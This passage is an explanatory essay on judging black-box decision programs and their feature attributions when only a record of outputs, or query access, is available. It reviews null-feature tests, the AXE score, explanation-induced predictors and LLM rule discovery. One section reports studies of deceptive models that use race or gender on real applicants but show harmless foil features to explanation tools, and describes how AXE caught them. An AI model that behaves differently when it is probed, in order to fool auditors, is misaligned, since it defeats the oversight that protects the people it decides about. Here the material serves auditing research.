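A stricter version of the test shuffles verdicts only among people with the same income. In that record everyone with the same income got the same verdict, so shuffling changes nothing, and we would correctly conclude that the postcode adds no information once we know income. But this works only if somebody recorded the income.

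The test also assumes that any output could have gone to any case. Suppose the bank switched to a stricter program in June, the same month an advertising campaign brought in younger customers. Age would then be associated with refusal even if neither program used it. Shuffling within each month would avoid this mistake.

A negative result can also be wrong. For the program that refuses people when exactly one of two warning flags is set, the difference for each flag is zero, and every shuffle gives a difference at least as large. We could instead test how often chance would make the two flags together determine the output. With eight cases spread evenly over the four combinations of flags, that happens in 6 of 70 arrangements, so even a perfect pattern would be unconvincing. With 16 cases, it happens in 6 of 12,870. But an analyst with 20 features would have to allow for testing 190 pairs.

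### Why a record can't rule out every feature

Suppose a long record contains 1,000 people with a missed payment and 1,000 without, and the program approved exactly half of each group. The difference in approval rates is zero, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that missed payments, taken alone, have little association with the verdicts.

Finding no association between the recorded features and the verdicts isn't evidence that the program ignored those features. In the example of the two warning flags, if the bank recorded only the first, and the second is set for half of all applicants independently of everything on record, the refusal rate is 50 per cent for every recorded combination of features. The verdicts then look like coin tosses, but changing the recorded flag would reverse every decision. No test on this record could reveal that, even if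 the record covered a million people.

So a record can show at most that its features don't help to predict the output. The best evidence for that comes from people who match on every recorded feature but got different verdicts. If their verdicts vary as much as everyone else's, the program was random or relied on something unrecorded, possibly together with recorded features. An applicant with query access could learn more by resubmitting the same application with the recorded flag changed, provided the hidden flag stayed the same.

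### Features built to do nothing

People with access to the whole network can construct a feature they know contributes nothing and check whether an attribution method gives it credit. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, did this with a network that classifies images. They started from random noise and adjusted one small patch until the network gave a high score to some class, say "goldfish". They then made a second patch that raised the score for another class but left the goldfish score almost unchanged, whether or not the first patch was there. An attribution method should give this *null* patch no credit for the goldfish score.

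Across 1,000 such images, many popular methods gave the null patch a lot of attribution. The measure compares the attribution inside the patch with the total, so lower is better. Extremal Perturbation scored 0.047 and GradCAM 0.135, but integrated gradients scored 0.534 and DeepSHAP 1.03. DeepSHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, which give zero to a feature that never changes the output. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that its computational shortcut breaks this guarantee.

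Another of their tests resembles the coin. The image contains a single patch, which raises the score for one class and has no effect on a second. Most methods still highlighted the patch when used to explain the second class's score, with GradCAM the clear exception. Extremal Perturbation failed this test despite doing well on the other one, so passing one test doesn't make a method reliable in general. Extremal Perturbation also tended to credit only one of two patches when either was enough for the output.

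Someone with only a record can apply the same idea by adding a column of coin tosses to it. The black box can't have used that column, so its share of the attribution shows how much the method credits noise. If a real feature's share is no larger, the attribution gives little reason to think the black box used it. This only checks against chance, however. The unused features that cause the most trouble, like the postcode, are correlated with features that the program does use, and a random column isn't.

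### Predicting outputs from the top features

In most cases nobody knows the true attributions or has a feature that certainly did nothing. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score that requires neither. They call it AXE, and the idea behind it is that important features should help people predict the output. For each case, the procedure is:

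1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative.
2. Find the k recorded cases that are nearest on those features alone.
3. Predict the target's output from the outputs of those neighbours.
4. Compare the prediction with what the black box returned.

The score is the share of correct predictions. Different cases can have different top features, so the neighbours change with the explanation. To avoid choosing n, one can repeat the procedure for every value and combine the results.

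In one example, four well-known methods explain the same prediction that a patient has diabetes, but give different accounts of which measurements mattered. With four features and five neighbours, the SHAP explanation scores 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and a plain gradient method 0.4.

AXE never runs the black box on new inputs, so a refused applicant with a record of past cases could use it. Rawal and colleagues chose this deliberately, because many rival scores are computed by changing the supposedly important features and measuring how far the output moves. LIME and SHAP produce their explanations in roughly the same way, so these scores will tend to favour them and similar methods.

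One test of AXE used a black box known to return 1 when X1 was positive and to ignore X2. The data came from four clusters of 5,000 points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the point (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on X1 all have the output 1, so an explanation that ranks X1 first scores about 1.0. The nearest neighbours on X2 come from both sides of the boundary at X1 = 0, so an explanation that ranks X2 first scores about 0.5. Another score, based on changing the inputs, couldn't distinguish the two explanations when the changes were small, because a small change to X1 doesn't move the point across the boundary. Larger changes distinguished them but often produced points unlike any in the data.

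In a harder test, Rawal and colleagues tried ten deceptive models of the kind that Mase and colleagues warn about, on data about credit, reoffending and crime. The models used a protected feature, race or gender, to decide about real people, but used harmless "foil" features on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates. Explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on AXE, and those that named a foil scored between 0.68 and 0.77. AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for all ten models, while one score based on changing inputs failed for three of them and another failed for seven.

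This is a good result for a method that needs so little access, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret. Explanations that named other features, which the models also ignored on real people, scored between 0.53 and 0.79. An irrelevant feature can score well just because one output is common. If a black box approved 90 per cent of applicants at random, always predicting approval would be right 90 per cent of the time, so almost any attribution would score about 0.9 with enough neighbours. An AXE score should therefore be compared with the score for always guessing the more common output.

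A further problem is that attributions for the eight coin tosses can get a perfect score. As published, the algorithm doesn't leave the target out when it looks for neighbours, so a case can help to predict itself. Suppose we do leave it out, and take the top two features for each case by cohort Shapley. For 000 these are x1 and x2, and the only other case that matches on both is 001, whose output is also 1, so the prediction is correct. The same procedure predicts all eight cases correctly. (For 001 and 110 all three features tie, but any two of them give the correct prediction.)

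Few sequences would fit the tidy rule this well, but the example shows that a high score on a short record can come from chance. If we tossed the coin for eight new cases, the old pattern would predict about four of them correctly.

### When an unused feature scores as well

In their known-rule test, Rawal and colleagues made X2 uninformative by making each of its values equally common on both sides of the boundary. If we kept only the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the black box would still ignore X2, but X2 would almost always have the same sign as X1. The nearest neighbours on X2 would then have the right output, so ranking X2 first would also score about 1.0.

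Weaker correlations give intermediate scores. Suppose we predict each of the 100 loan applicants' verdicts from the verdicts of the other applicants with the same income, or with the same postcode. Ranking income first scores 1.0 and ranking postcode first scores 0.8, although the program never received a postcode. If nobody had recorded income, postcode would be the best explanation available.

An unused feature can even score higher than the features the program uses. Suppose a program approves anyone with at least two of three strengths: a steady job, low debts and a home. Half of all applicants have each strength, independently of the others, so any one strength predicts the verdict 75 per cent of the time. A bank clerk also writes "good" on every file with at least two strengths, but the program never sees this note. With n = 1, an explanation that names the clerk's note would score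 1.0, and one that names a steady job would score 0.75.

AXE therefore measures how well the top features predict the output, which doesn't show whether the program used them. The measure is still useful to someone who wants to anticipate the program's decisions. Rawal and colleagues defend it on those grounds, citing user studies in which the helpful explanations were the ones that let people predict what a model would do.

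In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) use AXE to tell models apart. A *Rashomon set* is a group of models that make similar predictions, perhaps by different mechanisms. The researchers argue that a good check should reveal those different mechanisms. They criticise scores that compare an explanation's ranking of features with the order of a model's weights. For example, if one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.3, such a score would give the same explanation the same mark for both, although the two features differ much more in importance in the first model.

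The paper reports the same ten deceptive models and concludes that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions". That seems too strong, because AXE's only information about the black box is its recorded outputs. If two models return the same outputs for every recorded case, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, even if the models work differently. For example, AXE can't distinguish the income rule from the tenure rule on the four loans, because attributions to income and to home ownership both score perfectly. In the experiments, the protected feature did drive the decisions on real people, and no tested alternative predicted those decisions as well. An auditor of an unknown model would have to show separately that no unprotected feature, recorded or not, could account for the same pattern.

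### Rebuilding the black box from an explanation

A more demanding check is whether an explanation can reproduce the outputs for cases it wasn't based on. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn each explanation into a predictor. For SHAP, they take a feature such as income, sort the explained cases by it into up to 20 groups, average the feature's attributions within each group, and join the averages into a curve. They repeat this for every feature. To predict the output for a new person, they read one value off each curve and add these values to a constant. They fit nothing else, so a good prediction has to come from the explanation.

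The study compared SHAP and LIME with two methods that produce curves directly. A *partial dependence plot* shows the average prediction when every case is given the same value of a feature. *Accumulated local effects* add up the changes in the prediction over small steps in the feature. The study covered 13 real datasets, nine artificial designs and four kinds of model. The table below gives results for the real data.

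| Predictor | Match with the black box (R²) | Prediction of real outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | | 0.900 |
| From SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| From partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| From accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| From LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

The two columns measure different things. *AUC* is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case, such as someone who has diabetes, above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The black box scored 0.917 and the SHAP-derived predictor scored 0.895, so the two were nearly as good at predicting real outcomes. These scores don't show that the SHAP-derived predictor described the black box, because the additive model, which adds a curve for each feature, scored 0.900 without using the black box or an explanation.

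*R²* is closer to what an applicant wants to know. It is 1 if the predictor reproduces the black box's outputs perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average. SHAP's score of 0.798 means its curves account for about 80 per cent of the variation in the outputs. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the score fell to −0.416, so it depends on what the explanation contains.

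Some other ways of building a predictor would fail that test. For instance, one could sum the SHAP attributions for each nearby case and average those sums. But the attributions for a case always add up to its output minus the average output, however they are divided among the features. Invented attributions with the same sums would therefore give the same predictions.

Selbæk and Hammer also built a predictor without using any explanation method. They averaged the black box's outputs within each range of a feature's values to get a curve for each feature, then fitted a weight to each curve. An outsider with only a record of inputs and outputs could build it too. This predictor reached an R² of 0.781, while curves from SHAP, accumulated local effects and partial dependence, also with fitted weights, reached 0.823, 0.806 and 0.805. These explanations, which require query access, did better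 by a fairly small margin, and the difference for accumulated local effects was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

This check can't settle the dispute about unused features either. In the study's tests on models made of decision trees, the scores of the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP differed by less than 0.001. Attributions can divide credit differently among correlated features and still predict the outputs about equally well.

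The predictors also add up each input's effect separately, so they miss combinations. With the two warning flags, SHAP correctly gives each flag half the credit for a refusal. But a set flag counts towards refusal for people without the other flag and against it for people with both, so each curve is flat. The predictor then gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of refusal, and a correct explanation scores zero. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their method can't give an explanation a higher score for describing interactions.

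They then deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality scores rated the intact versions better. Their own score did so 97 per cent of the time, and an established one called faithfulness correlation did so 98 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. Two scores that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features rated the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time, so a short, clear explanation can still be wrong.

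Selbæk and Hammer think their results count against Rudin's advice to use readable models, because a black box with an explanation keeps its accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the additive model. But the additive model came within 0.017 of the black box on average, and nobody has to infer how it works, which seems at least as good an argument for a bank to use the readable model.

For someone with a record of verdicts, the most useful part of this approach is the test on unseen cases. The applicant could compute cohort Shapley attributions from half of the record, turn them into curves, and use the curves to predict the verdicts in the other half. If the black box decided by flipping a coin, the predictions would do no better than guessing, except by luck. That result would show that the attributions had captured nothing that carries over to new cases, though it wouldn't prove that the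 black box used no feature.

### Watching and asking

Another way to check an explanation is to have someone work out a black box's rule when the experimenter already knows it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) gave this task to language models, mainly GPT-4o, and compared watching a black box with querying it.

The black boxes were of three kinds: 100 short programs that transform lists of numbers, 46 rules for generating strings of letters (such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs), and an equation that determines which of two baskets of goods is worth more. When it could only observe, the model received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples. When it could query, it started with 10 examples and could then choose up to 50 inputs of its own, or propose an output and be told whether it was right. Another language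 model graded its description of each program or string rule. For the equation, the score measured how close the model's estimates were to the true numbers.

With random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10. Further examples still contained useful information, because a statistical method that applied Bayes' rule to a suitable set of hypotheses kept improving up to 100 examples. GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of black box when it chose its own queries.

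A program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o concluded that it sorted the list and returned the third smallest. GPT-4o could have rejected this hypothesis without any queries by checking it against the examples it already had. In the first example, the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, and the program returned 5, whereas the third smallest number is 51. Geng and colleagues call this kind of error *overcomplication*, and it accounted for 17 of the 20 failures they examined for programs. For the equation, 16 of 20 failures came from *overlooking*, where the model made too little use of the data.

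Queries might help because they produce better data or because choosing them makes the model test its own ideas. To separate the two, Geng and colleagues gave the results of GPT-4o's queries to a fresh copy of GPT-4o as ordinary examples, and the copy did worse than the model that had chosen the queries. Llama 3.3, another language model, also learned less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. So at least part of the benefit came from forming a hypothesis and trying to refute it. Letting GPT-4o analyse the data before making its queries raised its score for programs from 43 to 51, and for string rules from 24 to 35.

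Queries didn't always help. In another experiment, the black box was a board game with an unknown winning condition, and GPT-4o did no better when it chose its own positions to test. Geng and colleagues suggest that making up a board, a move and the expected result together involved too many steps.

All of these black boxes were deterministic and noise-free, and each had a rule to find. The experiments therefore don't show whether a language model would recognise that a coin has no rule or invent one, as GPT-4o did for the list.

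GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones do much better on at least one related task. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), published in October, includes a game called Model Auditor, in which an agent learns to probe an unfamiliar machine and predict its outputs. The machine has a hidden internal state, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Seven set-ups built on Opus 5, Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6-Sol all reached the reference score of 100 in their best attempts, usually by the second of five episodes. They didn't do so consistently, and their average scores ranged from 54.5 to 92.9. The tasks differ too much from those of Geng and colleagues for a direct comparison, but GPT-4o's plateau clearly doesn't show what current models can do with queries.

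Other recent benchmarks also distinguish between observing a system and testing it. *RevengeBench* (2026) has models reconstruct the code of hidden game-playing programs, 15 in each of five games. In one condition, the models only see recorded matches. In the other, they can also write opponents that force the hidden program into situations where it would probably contradict their current hypothesis. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) lets agents design their own probes before they make decisions. Its hidden rules include weighted sums, rules that require every condition to hold, and rules that require only one.

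An applicant who can't query the bank's program can't test it on an informative case, but she can look for an existing one, for instance by asking other customers whether any of them rents and has a high income.

Even with queries, an agent can predict a machine's outputs well without knowing its mechanism. *Learn2Play Bench* scores predictions and has separate criteria for whether the agent discovered the machine's actual structure, such as a component with two inputs that feeds a shared hidden state.
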